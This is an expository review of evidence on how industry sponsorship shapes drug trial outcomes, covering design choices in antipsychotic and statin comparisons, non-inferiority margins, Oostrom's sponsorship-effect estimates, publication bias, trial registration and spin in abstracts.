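Entry criteria can favor a newer drug. Risperidone had been on the market for more than five years when several competitors began testing their drugs against it, so some volunteers had probably already tried it without success. Enrolling them gives the new drug an advantage, but reports seldom stated whether the trial had excluded them. Criteria can also make a poor dose look suitable. Amisulpride works at low doses in patients whose main problems are "negative" symptoms, such as apathy, but hallucinations and delusions require higher doses.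 A trial sponsored by ziprasidone's maker enrolled patients with mainly negative symptoms and gave them 100 to 200 mg of amisulpride. According to the meta-analysis, the trial's report left out the scores for hallucinations and delusions.

The choice of statistics offers several options:

- When patients drop out, researchers can analyze only those who remain or carry forward each patient's last score. Heres and colleagues cite a report favoring sertindole over risperidone as a case where the first method may appear in detail because the second showed no significant difference.
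- Tests of memory and attention produce many scores. With twenty independent tests and no real difference, the chance of at least one "significant" result is 64 percent. One research group corrected for this in two studies but not in a comparable third.
- Some trials continued for up to a year with only the patients who had responded in the first weeks. Average improvement among those patients says little about everyone who started the drug.

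A sponsor can also choose to compare the drugs on a measure where the result is predictable. If its drug rarely causes weight gain and the competitor's often does, a trial that measures weight gain will almost certainly favor the sponsor's drug.

Reports often described favorable results in detail but omitted unfavorable ones or gave them a sentence at the end. In one example of spin, an abstract comparing quetiapine with risperidone reported a significant difference in movement problems that favored the sponsor's drug, but mentioned that drug's side effects without saying whether the differences in those were significant.

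Repeat publication makes one trial look like several. Researchers presented results from one trial comparing ziprasidone with risperidone on posters with different first authors, and other papers reused a trial's data without naming the original. A reader who counts papers would count the same patients more than once.

Heres and colleagues called their analysis speculative. They could not prove that any of these choices had changed a result, and thought only a "remake" of a trial without the suspected flaw could test that. They considered most of the choices subtle and saw no deliberate attempt to mislead. The two readers knew who the sponsors were, and other readers might judge the subtler choices differently. In psychiatric trials, observable design features explain little of the funding effect, according to one estimate discussed in the next section.

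They also defended industry trials, which often had better randomization, data management and auditing than others. The nine trials without company funding had only 9 to 113 patients per group. Public money was unlikely to pay for every trial needed in schizophrenia, so they preferred to improve company trials, for example by asking the competitor to suggest the dose of its own drug. Public funding does not guarantee a fair design either. The letter criticized a large US government-funded trial for giving unsuitable doses of three drugs. In that trial, 51 percent of patients assigned to olanzapine did not have to stop a previous antipsychotic, compared with 30 percent of those assigned to ziprasidone.

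### Statin trials funded by competing companies

In *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons*, Bero, Oostvogel and colleagues (2007) looked for the same pattern in 192 trials that compared a statin with another statin or a different kind of drug. They defined the test drug as the newer statin, or the only statin. Among the 95 industry-funded trials, the odds of a result favoring the test drug were 20 times as high when its maker had funded the trial (interval 4.4 to 93). The odds of a conclusion favoring it were 35 times as high (7 to 168). Both figures are adjusted for other trial features, such as blinding and sample size.

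The odds ratio of 20 for results corresponds to a smaller but still very large risk ratio of between 7 and 8. About 66 percent of trials funded by the test drug's maker had favorable results, so the odds ratio implies roughly 9 percent in the other company-funded trials. Bero and colleagues counted most ties as unfavorable to the test drug, so not every unfavorable result was a win for the competitor.

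Every trial in this comparison had industry funding, so, as with the sweetener reviews, companies' experience or procedures cannot easily explain the difference. Bero and colleagues found no clear difference in results when they compared industry-funded trials with all the others. Makers of test drugs and makers of competing drugs had opposite interests, so their effects on the results could cancel out. A review that records only whether industry paid for a trial, and not which company paid, can therefore miss a strong sponsor effect.

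Bero and colleagues could not identify the cause of the pattern. They pointed to two possible causes, selective publication and unequal doses. Nearly all of the 42 statin trials in an earlier review had compared unequal doses. More than a third of the 192 trials Bero and colleagues studied disclosed no funding source, but the pattern would disappear only if the losing company had secretly funded almost all of those trials. Adequately blinded trials were less likely to favor the test drug, with an odds ratio of 0.28 in comparisons between two statins.

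### Non-inferiority trials

A company does not always need to show that its drug is better. In a non-inferiority trial, researchers try to show that a new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a margin they set in advance. The new drug passes if even the unfavorable end of the confidence interval for the difference stays within the margin. An equivalence trial sets a margin in both directions.

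Suppose an existing drug helps 60 percent of patients, and a company tests a new drug against it with 200 patients in each group. The table gives the approximate chance that the trial succeeds when success is judged by a 95 percent confidence interval.

| What the trial must show | If the new drug is equally good | If it helps only 55% of patients |
|---|---|---|
| New drug is better | 2.5% | under 1% |
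| Less than 10 points worse | 53% | 17% |
| Less than 15 points worse | 86% | 53% |
| Less than 20 points worse | 98% | 86% |

With the widest margin, a drug that is truly worse will usually pass. Heres and colleagues found two ziprasidone trials in which the new drug had to achieve only a little over 60 percent of the competitor's improvement in symptom scores. That requirement is easy to meet because patients on a placebo improve too. If the older drug lowers scores by 20 points and a placebo lowers them by 10, a new drug could pass by lowering them just over 12 points, about 2 more than the placebo.

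Non-inferiority trials have legitimate uses, since a drug that works about as well as an existing one may be safer or cheaper. They can also require fewer patients than superiority trials, unless the margin is narrow, and showing non-inferiority may be enough for approval.

*Head-to-head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored* (Flacco, Manzoli and colleagues, 2015) covers 319 head-to-head trials with at least 100 patients each, drawn from a random half of the randomized trials listed in the PubMed database for 2011. Companies funded 182 of them, which included 82 percent of all the patients. About 31 percent of the company-funded trials used non-inferiority or equivalence designs, compared with about 20 percent of the others. Of the 57 company-funded trials with these designs, 55 succeeded.

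Soonawala, Dekkers and colleagues (2016), in *Noninferiority is (too) common in noninferiority trials*, replied with their own data on 175 non-inferiority comparisons from 1993 to 2009. The new treatment succeeded in 83 percent, with no important difference by funder. They called the design very "safe" for industry and other interested parties. A high success rate is not itself a sign of bias, because researchers commonly plan a trial to have an 80 or 90 percent chance of success if the two drugs are equally good. Honest trials of similar drugs should therefore usually succeed. The success rate also doesn't show whether the margin was small enough to be meaningful to patients.

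Non-inferiority designs don't account for the whole funding effect in the 2011 trials either. Overall, 82 percent of company-funded trials favored the new treatment, compared with 63 percent of the others, a risk ratio of 1.31. Among superiority trials alone, the figures were about 75 and 60 percent, calculated from the counts in Flacco and colleagues. A smaller comparison, *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, found a similar gap in trials against an active treatment (85 and 71 percent), but the difference was not statistically significant.

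A trial that both manufacturers funded and helped design could prevent some of these problems, because each would have a reason to object to an unfair dose of its own drug, but such trials are rare. *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials* examined 577 registered trials involving 15 large companies and found that all 15 strongly preferred to be the only industry sponsor. In the 2011 sample, only 3 of the 182 company-funded trials compared the products of two companies that both funded the trial.

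## Tests of whether sponsors bias trials or choose likely winners

The main innocent explanation for the funding effect is that companies choose trials they are likely to win. They know a great deal about their own drugs, and large trials are expensive, so they have good reason to be selective. A company that chooses well will have more successes than a public funder, even if nobody distorts anything. The head-to-head trials in which each maker's drug won count against this explanation, but they are a small part of the literature. To find out how much the choice of drugs matters elsewhere, researchers have tracked down unpublished trials and compared trials of the same drug paid for by different funders.

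### The case for likely winners

Fries and Krishnan made this argument about drugs for arthritis and related diseases in *Equipoise, design bias, and randomized controlled trials* (2004). They read 45 abstracts of company-sponsored randomized trials from the 2001 meeting of the American College of Rheumatology. The results favored the sponsor's drug in all 45. They doubted that poor methods explained this, because most of the trials had academic authors and the companies had designed them to withstand FDA scrutiny.

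In Fries and Krishnan's account, a company tests a promising compound in the laboratory, in animals and then in small groups of people before it considers a large trial. Most compounds fail along the way, and the company has a lot of data on those that survive. Its staff and consultants then choose the patients, dose, length, outcomes and comparator that are likely to produce a positive result. Fries had often taken part in discussions about these choices. A large trial can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Fries and Krishnan thought no company would spend that much without considerable confidence in the outcome. In a letter in reply, *Equipoise, design bias and randomized controlled trials*, Schimetta agreed that companies generally cannot afford trials that fail.

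Fries and Krishnan called this process "design bias" but largely defended it because it saves money and exposes fewer patients to useless or toxic drugs. However, the term covers both dropping weak drugs early, which does not harm the evidence, and choosing patients, doses and comparators that favor the drug, which can mislead a doctor even when every number is accurate.

Felson and Glantz (2004), in *A surplus of positive trials*, replied that even a perfect choice of drugs would not produce 45 wins out of 45. A trial with 80 percent power has an 80 percent chance of detecting the expected benefit when that benefit is real, so one in five trials of a drug that works should fail. At that rate, 45 successes in a row would happen about once in 23,000 attempts, and even at 90 percent power, about once in 115.

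Felson and Glantz suspected that some failures had gone unpublished and that some of the "positive" trials had succeeded only on a secondary measure. They also described a hyaluronic acid injection for knee arthritis that had remarkably good results in two trials sponsored by its maker but did not work at all in a third, where it was the comparator for another injection.

Fries and Krishnan thought publication bias was too small to explain their result. In one set of cancer trials, researchers had published 81 percent of the positive trials and 70 percent of the negative ones. At those rates, if 50 percent of all trials were positive, only about 54 percent of published trials would be positive. Felson and Glantz countered with the example of chemotherapy for ovarian cancer, which appeared to save lives until researchers included unpublished trials in the analysis.

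### Equipoise and what each explanation predicts

Equipoise is uncertainty about which of two treatments is better. Many ethicists hold that doctors should randomize patients only when this uncertainty exists, because otherwise they knowingly give some patients the worse treatment. Benjamin Djulbegovic, who studies cancer trials, predicted that if researchers cannot tell in advance which treatment is better, new treatments should do better than standard ones in about half of trials and worse in the rest.

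If researchers don't know in advance which treatment is better, new treatments should win about half the time. Djulbegovic and colleagues tested this prediction on multiple myeloma trials in *The uncertainty principle and industry-sponsored research* (2000), which the 2003 review by Lexchin and colleagues included. The trials with nonprofit funding fit the prediction. The commercial trials favored the new treatment well over half the time, and they often compared it with a placebo, which made its success easier to predict.

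Fries and Krishnan accepted that company trials are predictable but rejected the ethical objection. They argued that a patient decides whether to join a trial, not which treatment to receive in it. If a new drug will probably reduce pain by 40 percent and the standard drug reduces it by 20 percent, a patient who joins can expect an average reduction of 30 percent, which is better than usual care. Felson and Glantz answered that researchers rarely know such values in advance, and that sponsors have an interest in estimating them generously. *Ethics of randomised controlled trials* (2004), a commentary defending equipoise, points out that sponsors and doctors often care about different outcomes. A company may be sure its drug will improve a laboratory reading while doctors remain unsure whether patients will feel better.

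The possible causes of the funding effect predict different results in two kinds of comparison.

| If the funding effect comes from | Counting all trials, including unpublished ones | Comparing published trials of the same two drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Better drugs | Gap remains | Gap disappears |
| Weaker comparators | Gap remains | Gap disappears |
| Unpublished failures | Gap disappears | Gap remains |
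| Doses, patients or analyses that favor the sponsor | Gap remains | Gap remains |

Publicly funded trials roughly fit Djulbegovic's prediction. *Treatment success in pragmatic randomised controlled trials* (Dent and Raftery, 2011) examined 51 trials funded by the UK's Health Technology Assessment programme, which publishes every trial whatever the result. The new treatment did better in 61 percent of 85 comparisons, with an interval from 49.9 to 71.6 percent. Dent and Raftery judged this compatible with equipoise because the interval includes 50 percent, but it barely does, and a true figure of 70 percent would fit equally well. Only 8 percent of the trials tested drugs, so this sample is a poor benchmark for company trials. One hypothesis is that companies succeed more often because they know their drugs better, which Dent and Raftery called testable but unconfirmed.

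### Registered trials and unpublished results

Trial registers include studies that never reach a journal. Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl (2010), in *Outcome reporting among drug trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov*, used the main US register to find 546 trials from 2000 to 2006 in five classes of drug, including antidepressants and cholesterol-lowering drugs. They found publications for 362 of the trials.

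Among published trials, 85 percent of those funded mainly by industry had positive outcomes, compared with 50 percent of those funded by government and 72 percent of those funded by nonprofit and similar organizations. Within this last group, 85 percent of the trials that also had industry contributions were positive, compared with 61 percent of those without.

Industry trials were more often in the later phases of testing, after weak drugs had dropped out. I.M. Matters' *Industry trial registrations indicate positive publication bias* (2010), a summary from the American College of Physicians, reports that the association persisted after the researchers adjusted for phase. A preference for placebos doesn't explain it either, because industry's controlled trials used an active comparator more often than other sponsors' did. But the industry trials were larger, with a median of 306 participants,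 and industry and other sponsors may still have tested different drugs.

The register did not solve the problem of missing results either. Bourgeois and colleagues could not find publications for a third of the trials, and they did not know how those trials had turned out. Only 32 percent of industry trials were published within two years of completion, compared with 56 percent of nonprofit trials without industry contributions. Companies may have withheld unfavorable results, or they may have taken longer to write up large trials.

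In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a lawsuit with New York State by agreeing to post the results of all its trials online, published or not. *Treatment Success in Cancer* (Djulbegovic, Kumar and colleagues, 2013) used these results to compare the company's late-stage cancer trials with those of the NCIC Clinical Trials Group, a Canadian academic network that also supplied its unpublished results. The percentages below are shares of treatment comparisons, because some trials contained more than one.

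| | GlaxoSmithKline (40 trials) | Canadian group (77 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistically significant result for the new treatment | 42% | 25% |
| Investigators judged the new treatment superior | 80% | 44% |
| Significant results against placebo or no treatment | 11 of 11 | 3 of 10 |
| Comparisons of drugs for nausea | 74% | 17% |
| Survival as the primary outcome | 6% | 48% |

Unpublished failures cannot explain this gap, because the count includes them. But the two groups tested very different treatments. GlaxoSmithKline mostly studied drugs for nausea, including the highly successful ondansetron, and it is easier to show that a drug reduces nausea than that it prolongs life. When Djulbegovic and colleagues looked only at drugs for nausea, the average benefit was nearly the same in both groups, with odds ratios of 0.52 and 0.55. The difference in benefit was also not significant in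 trials that used an active treatment as the comparator.

Better drugs and easier comparisons therefore seem to account for much of the company's advantage. The advantage also faded, and in the study's last decade the two groups had similar success. Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell whether blockbuster drugs had become harder to find or public criticism had changed how companies designed trials. Their evidence comes from one company in one field, and most of the subgroups are small.

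### The same drugs with different funders

*Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) avoided the problem of different drugs by comparing trials of the same ones. Wyeth, for example, was the sole funder of 14 trials that compared its antidepressant venlafaxine (Effexor) with Eli Lilly's fluoxetine (Prozac). Venlafaxine did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials with other funding.

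Oostrom took her trials from two large meta-analyses of antidepressants and antipsychotics. Her main analysis covers 509 published double-blind trials with 1,215 treatment groups. She counted a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer had funded the trial, employed one of the authors, published the data on its website, or appeared in the authors' acknowledgments or declarations of interest. This definition is broader than funding alone, but leaving out drugs that qualified solely through a declared interest reduced the main estimate only slightly.

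She used the same measures of success throughout, whatever the papers had emphasized. For antidepressants this was the share of patients whose depression score fell by at least half, usually after eight weeks. For antipsychotics it was the average improvement on a symptom scale. She then subtracted the result in the placebo group, or in the least effective group if the trial had no placebo.

Trials of the antidepressant paroxetine against a placebo show the method.

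| | Improved on paroxetine | Improved on placebo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paroxetine sponsored | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Paroxetine not sponsored | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The estimated effect of sponsorship is 16 minus 2, or 14 percentage points, which economists call a difference-in-differences estimate. Patients in the sponsored trials improved more on both treatments, perhaps because those trials enrolled different kinds of patients, and subtracting the placebo result adjusts for this.

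Paroxetine illustrates the method but only weakly supports the conclusion. Oostrom's online appendix lists 29 sponsored paroxetine groups and only one unsponsored group. If the trial with the unsponsored group had 100 patients in each group, the average in her sample, chance could easily have moved its 2-point difference by 12 points in either direction. Across all five drugs that she could compare with a placebo in this way, the average sponsorship effect was 9.5 points. The effect was positive for four of the five drugs, for 18 of 25 pairs of antidepressants and for 9 of 12 pairs of antipsychotics.

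To combine the pairs, Oostrom used a regression of this form:

relative efficacy = constant + β × sponsored + controls + drug-in-pair term + error

"Sponsored" is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. The drug-in-pair term gives each drug its own baseline against each competitor, so paroxetine has one baseline against a placebo and another against fluoxetine. β therefore measures only how much better a drug does when its maker is involved, and a drug that beats its competitor regardless of who sponsors the trial does not raise it. The controls adjust for the period of publication and the rating scale.

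| Measure | Average across all groups | Change with sponsorship |
|---|---|---|
| Relative efficacy | 0.35 standard deviations | +0.17 |
| Significantly better than the comparison group | 24% | +10 points |
| Most effective treatment in its trial | 39% | +28 points |

The standard error of the main estimate, 0.17, implies an interval from about 0.07 to 0.27, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Drug Discovery News' *Sponsorship effect* reported that sponsored drugs appeared 49 percent more effective, because 0.17 is 49 percent of the average of 0.35. This percentage is easy to misread because the average includes placebo groups and other least effective groups, which score zero by definition. The average is therefore lower than the typical benefit of an active drug over a placebo.

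The effect on which drug comes first is much larger than the effect on significance, probably because many of these drugs perform about equally well. A small change in scores can then put a different drug first without making the difference significant.

The estimated effect of sponsorship was larger for pairs of drugs whose trials were all industry-funded (0.25 standard deviations) than for pairs with at least one trial without company involvement (0.16). Oostrom's explanation is that rival companies have opposite interests, whereas a public funder has no stake in either drug. Both estimates are imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance, but its direction agrees with the results of the head-to-head trials.

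### Better drugs, weaker comparators and a remaining gap

Oostrom found that the likely-winner explanation is partly right. Sponsored groups did better by 0.38 standard deviations before adjusting for which drugs the trials tested, and by 0.17 among trials that compared the same two drugs. More than half of the raw gap therefore came from differences in what the trials compared. But some of that share arose because placebo groups are never sponsored and naturally do worse, not because companies were good at choosing drugs.

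Companies also chose weaker competitors. When Oostrom compared trials of the same drug, the competitor in sponsored trials was less effective by 0.13 standard deviations, judged by how it had performed in other trials. But this contributed little to the gap in relative efficacy, which was 0.18 after adjusting only for the drug being tested and 0.17 after also adjusting for its competitor.

Timing could also produce a misleading gap. A drug needs good early results to win approval, and some drugs get them partly by luck. Later trials, which companies are less likely to fund, would then tend to show worse results. The estimate fell to 0.15 when the analysis was restricted to trials published after approval, and to 0.14 when it was adjusted for years since approval. Both estimates remained statistically significant, so early luck is at most a small part of the explanation.

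Other checks reduced the effect more. Giving larger trials more weight lowered it to 0.10, which suggests that small trials contribute much of it. Dropping trials from before 1991 also lowered it to 0.10. The effect seems real in both analyses, but it is probably smaller than the headline figure in large or recent trials.

The evidence is also more limited than one would expect from 509 trials. Only 54 had no sponsored drug, and only about a third of the treatment groups come from trials whose exact set of drugs was tested both with and without a particular sponsor. Oostrom gained more comparisons by splitting trials of three or more treatments into pairs. Newer drugs contribute little because few people other than their makers have tested them.

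For antipsychotics alone, the estimate was 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from about −0.03 to 0.21. This is compatible with no effect or with one almost as large as the 0.22 estimated for antidepressants. The small estimate fits the later meta-analysis of head-to-head antipsychotic trials, which found that sponsorship made little difference to symptom scores even though the trials' abstracts contradicted one another.

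The effect tended to be larger for drugs that came early in their class and for drugs with more prescriptions. Companies may have more reason to seek impressive results when a drug has a large market, but those results may also be why the drug is prescribed so often.

### Unpublished trials or trial design?

If drugs look better when their makers are involved, the companies may be withholding unfavorable results or running trials that favor their products. Oostrom tested both explanations.

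She had results for 77 unpublished trials. For sponsored drugs, an improvement of one standard deviation in relative efficacy was associated with a 15-percentage-point increase in the chance of publication. For other drugs, the increase was 3 points and not statistically significant. This is what we would expect if companies publish their successes more readily than their failures.

It is harder to estimate how much of the sponsorship effect this explains, because most unpublished trials are unavailable. Oostrom added copies of the 77 trials in place of the missing ones, under three assumptions about how many are missing. The middle column below is calculated from her trial counts.

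| Assumption | Share of trials unpublished | Reduction in the sponsorship effect |
|---|---|---|
| The 77 are the only unpublished trials | 13% | 20% |
| Each of the 77 represents four trials | 38% | about 50% |
| Four trials took place for each one in the sample | about 75% | about 90% |

The last assumption comes from the US register. Of 163 comparable antidepressant trials registered from 2006 to 2010, 23 percent had results in Oostrom's sample. To match that rate, she counted each unpublished trial 19 times, so 77 trials represent almost 1,500. In those 77, sponsored drugs did worse than the same drugs without sponsorship, by about 0.18 standard deviations according to the estimates in the appendix, so each added copy moves the overall effect closer to zero. Nobody knows whether the trials that remain hidden show the same pattern, and some registered trials may never have finished.

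Turner's study of antidepressants allows a rough check of the 90 percent figure. It found that 23 of the 74 trials in the FDA's files, or 31 percent, were unpublished. Under Oostrom's assumptions, that share implies a reduction of between 20 and 50 percent. The true reduction could be higher, because companies may publish a smaller share of the trials they run after approval, which the FDA's files for new drugs would not include. Publication bias is probably a substantial part of the explanation, but 90 percent is closer to an upper bound than a best estimate.

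Oostrom's data on trial design covered each trial's size, length and dose, and patients' age, sex, initial severity and dropout rate. Among trials of the same pair of drugs, sponsored trials took place about four years earlier and had slightly older patients, but were otherwise similar. Adjusting for all these features left the effect almost unchanged at 0.16, as did comparing only groups with the same minimum dose.

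Oostrom also allowed for features that might help one drug and hurt another. She estimated how well each feature predicted each drug's results, then checked whether sponsored groups had the features that suited their drug. The observed features accounted for only about 4 percent of the sponsorship effect, but the interval runs from −38 to 45 percent. (A negative figure would mean that sponsors had chosen features that worked against their own drugs.) The dose was missing for 23 percent of treatment groups and the share of women for 45 percent. She filled in the missing values with averages, which makes real differences harder to detect.

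This result seems to conflict with the head-to-head trials, where Heres and colleagues found many design choices that could have favored the sponsor. There are several ways in which both can be right:

- Many of those choices are missing from Oostrom's data. She could not observe how quickly doctors raised the dose or whether patients had already failed to improve on the competitor.
- Her method removes others. Choosing a weak competitor cannot affect a comparison within the same pair of drugs, and emphasizing a flattering secondary measure cannot affect an analysis that uses the same measure for every trial.
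- Her antidepressant trials provide most of the evidence for the effect, while Heres and colleagues studied antipsychotics.
- An interval that reaches 45 percent leaves room for design to matter a good deal.

An unfair dose can decide the result of one trial, but unfair doses may be too rare to raise the average across hundreds of trials. Oostrom's finding is good evidence that sponsors don't routinely gain an advantage through the basic features she measured, but weak evidence about subtler choices. She told Drug Discovery News that she had no reliable data on side effects and could not rule out manipulation of results.

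### Registration and responses to the study

If companies hide failures, making them register trials in advance should reduce the sponsorship effect. Since 2005 a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. Oostrom estimated a sponsorship effect of 0.22 standard deviations before the requirement and 0.07 after it, a statistically significant drop. The estimated effect was zero among registered trials and 0.19 among the others. That difference is significant only at the 10 percent level, and just 12 percent of the treatment groups came from registered trials.

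Oostrom could not separate the effect of registration from other changes at about the same time. A 2007 US law required companies to report the results of many trials, and journals and researchers were paying more attention to missing data. Studies in other fields that compare trials before and after registration rules face the same difficulty.

The registration result is also hard to reconcile with her largest estimate of publication bias, which assumes that about three-quarters of trials are missing, based on trials registered from 2006 to 2010, and that the missing ones are mostly unfavorable to the sponsor. If so, the registered trials that were published should still show a strong sponsorship effect, but they show little or none. Registration may have made companies less selective about which trials they publish, even though many still go unpublished. Or the missing trials may have been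 less unfavorable than the 77 she could observe. With so few registered trials, the result could also be due to chance.

Oostrom calculated that removing this effect, by taking 0.17 standard deviations off each drug's results, would reduce the share of drugs in her sample with FDA approval from 77 to 70 percent, or about two drugs, and reduce prescriptions by 8 to 18 percent. These figures assume that efficacy in published trials directly determines approvals and sales, but the FDA can also see unpublished trials. The figures would be too high if regulators and doctors already discount company trials.

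Kush Dhody, the president of a contract research company, told Drug Discovery News that the findings may not apply to other kinds of drug and that the study could not fully account for unpublished trials. Sponsorship could bias trials of psychiatric drugs more or less than trials of other drugs. Observers rate the outcomes on subjective scales, which leave more room for bias than laboratory tests do. But it is also hard to predict which patients will respond, so it is harder to design a trial that favors one drug. Oostrom has released her code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared. Repeating the work on another class of drugs would require several close substitutes and enough trials by different funders, and few classes have both.

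## Close readings that find conclusions stronger than the data

Oostrom's estimates don't cover how authors described their results. To study the wording, researchers rate each paper's results and conclusions separately, then compare both ratings by funder. If sponsored papers have more favorable conclusions but similar results, better drugs are an unlikely explanation, because a better drug should improve the results too.

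### Comparing conclusions with results

*Financial ties and concordance between results and conclusions in meta-analyses* (Yank, Rennie and Bero, 2007) applied this method to 124 meta-analyses of drugs for high blood pressure. It counted a result as favorable only if it was statistically significant in the drug's favor, and a conclusion as favorable only if the meta-analysts favored the drug. Neutral, unclear or negative results and conclusions counted as unfavorable. Forty-nine of the meta-analyses each had financial ties to a single drug company. In 12 of these, the only evidence of the tie was in the first author's earlier papers.

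Of the 49 meta-analyses with ties to one drug company, 27 (55 percent) had favorable results, but 45 (92 percent) had favorable conclusions. At least 18 therefore had conclusions that favored the drug without a significant result to support them. Ties to one company made no significant difference to the results, but they raised the odds of a favorable conclusion by a factor of 5.11 after adjustment for the quality of the meta-analysis (confidence interval 1.54 to 16.92). The unadjusted odds ratio of 4.09 implies that 55 of the other 75 meta-analyses (73 percent) also had favorable conclusions, so favorable conclusions were only about 1.25 times as common among those with ties to one company. In meta-analyses with nonprofit funding, results and conclusions agreed closely.

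In *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials*, Als-Nielsen and colleagues (2003) examined 370 individual trials from 25 Cochrane reviews. They recorded whether each paper recommended the experimental drug as the treatment of choice, and they adjusted for how well the drug had worked. Papers recommended the drug in 51 percent of trials with for-profit funding, 35 percent with mixed funding, 30 percent with no named funder, and 16 percent with nonprofit funding.

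The for-profit and nonprofit percentages give an odds ratio of about 5.5. After adjustment for the size of the benefit, side effects, the comparator, the number of patients and the quality of the methods, it was still 5.3 (interval 2.0 to 14.4). Larger benefits and milder side effects therefore explain little of the gap in recommendations. However, Als-Nielsen and colleagues measured benefit by the outcome that the Cochrane reviewers had pooled, and a trial's authors may have based their recommendation on another outcome, on which the drug did better. The study also cannot show who shaped the wording, which could have come from authors who believed in the drug or from writers the company hired.

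### Matching reviews of the same drugs

*Cochrane reviews compared with industry supported meta-analyses and other meta-analyses* (Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche, 2006) paired Cochrane reviews with journal reviews that compared the same two drugs for the same disease and were published within two years of them. Of 1,596 Cochrane reviews, 175 compared two drugs, and the search produced 24 pairs. The table shows how many reviews recommended the experimental drug without reservations.

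| Support for the journal review | Pairs | Cochrane reviews | Journal reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 8 | 0 | 7 |
| Undeclared | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| Nonprofit or none | 7 | 2 | 1 |

The eighth industry-supported review had no conclusion, so every one that had a conclusion recommended the drug. Yet the estimated benefits were similar on average to those in the matching Cochrane reviews. Estimates within individual pairs differed more than chance would predict, partly because the paired reviews did not include exactly the same trials.

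The Cochrane reviewers were more cautious mainly because they doubted the quality or relevance of the trials, in six of the eight pairs, and objected to the new drug's higher price, in seven. None of the industry-supported reviews treated price as a problem, and two cited analyses showing that the drug was worth its cost. Some of the gap is therefore a disagreement about money rather than about how well the drugs work.

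The journal reviews without industry support were as cautious as the Cochrane reviews, which suggests that Cochrane's common handbook, though it might make reviewers cautious whatever the evidence, is not the main explanation. Reviewers without industry money could still disagree. One pair of reviews on stroke prevention in patients with an irregular heartbeat covered the same trials, but the Cochrane review strongly favored warfarin and the other strongly favored antiplatelet drugs, because the authors weighed benefits and harms differently.

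Jørgensen and colleagues worked at a Cochrane center and knew which reviews were Cochrane's. They said their results needed replication because the sample was small. A 2008 follow-up, *Industry-supported meta-analyses compared with meta-analyses with non-profit or no support*, found a smaller gap. Four of 10 industry-supported meta-analyses recommended the drug without reservations, compared with 4 of 18 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In all four of those industry-supported meta-analyses, the supporting company sold the experimental drug but not its competitor. This was true of only three of the other six.

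Cochrane also found that results and conclusions agreed less often in sponsored studies than in independent ones (risk ratio 0.83, interval 0.70 to 0.98). If they agreed in 90 percent of independent studies, they would agree in about 75 percent of sponsored ones. Authors' own finances may also matter. Among the reviews of artificially sweetened drinks, Mandrioli and colleagues found five with favorable conclusions but unfavorable results. None of the five had industry sponsorship, but all had authors with financial ties to food companies.

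### The main forms of spin

A mismatch between results and conclusions shows that something went wrong in the writing, but not what. In 2010 Isabelle Boutron and colleagues examined 72 randomized trials whose primary outcome was not statistically significant. About 60 percent of the abstracts contained spin, which the researchers counted whatever the authors' motive. It usually takes one of these forms:

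- **Changing the subject.** The authors emphasize a secondary outcome, a subgroup or a different selection of patients, and say little about the primary outcome. In one set of wound-care trials, 32 of 43 papers reported at least one nonsignificant outcome in the main text, but only 12 of the 43 abstracts did.
- **Treating a failure to find a difference as proof that the treatments are equally good.**
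- **Claiming a benefit anyway.** The authors describe a nonsignificant difference as a "trend" or recommend the treatment without mentioning that the trial missed its primary outcome.

*Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an example from a later experiment by Boutron's group. A trial compared treatments A and B in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The primary outcome was the time until the cancer progressed. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression, was 0.92, with an interval from 0.74 to 1.14. Progression on treatment A could have been anywhere from 26 percent slower to 14 percent faster than on B. Boutron's group rewrote the published abstract to remove the spin.

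| | Published abstract | Rewritten abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Time to progression | A was "as effective as" B | A was "not more effective than" B |
| Deaths | Not mentioned | 35.4% with A, 33.5% with B |
| Duration of response | Significantly longer with A | Significantly longer with A |
| Conclusion | A was "at least as effective", and outcomes slightly favored it | A was not more effective |

Even if every number in the published abstract is correct, the data do not establish that A was at least as effective, because the interval includes the possibility that it was somewhat worse. The longer responses count in A's favor, though the same share of patients, 17.5 percent, responded to each treatment.

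### Does industry funding predict spin?

*'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports on spin. Seven of them, covering 1,110 studies, had funding data that could be pooled. Industry-funded studies were about as likely as others to contain spin (risk ratio 1.08, interval 0.87 to 1.34). Bero considers funding itself a source of bias, so she had no obvious reason to favor this result.

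Studies of single fields disagree:

- *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (2019) found spin in the conclusions of 41 of 93 abstracts of heart trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes. Spin in the main text had no significant association with industry funding.
- *Misleading Reporting (Spin) in Noninferiority Randomized Clinical Trials in Oncology* (2021) found spin in 75 percent of reports of unsuccessful non-inferiority trials. It was more common where there was no for-profit funding, although the sample was too small for firm conclusions.
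- *Spin reporting is common in pilot and feasibility trials* (2026) found spin in 22 of 23 industry-funded studies of hip and knee replacement and 16 of 21 nonprofit ones. A gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The paper also cites a review of wound-care trials in which 89 percent of industry-funded abstracts had spin, compared with 60 percent of those with nonprofit support.

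These findings can be consistent with Cochrane's ratio of 0.83, depending on how often results and conclusions agree in independent papers. Cochrane compared how often the two agree in sponsored and independent papers, while Chiu and colleagues counted how often papers contain spin. If results and conclusions agree in half of independent papers, a ratio of 0.83 means that they agree in about 42 percent of sponsored papers. Mismatches are then 1.17 times as common in sponsored papers, well within Chiu and colleagues' interval. If results and conclusions agree in 90 percent of independent papers, mismatches are about 2.5 times as common in sponsored ones, far outside that interval.

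Much of the research on spin covers trials with nonsignificant primary outcomes, where spin is common whoever funds the trial. Academics also have reasons to make a failed trial look useful, because journals and universities reward positive findings. Company funding may therefore add less spin to reports of these trials than to reports that would otherwise have had accurate conclusions.

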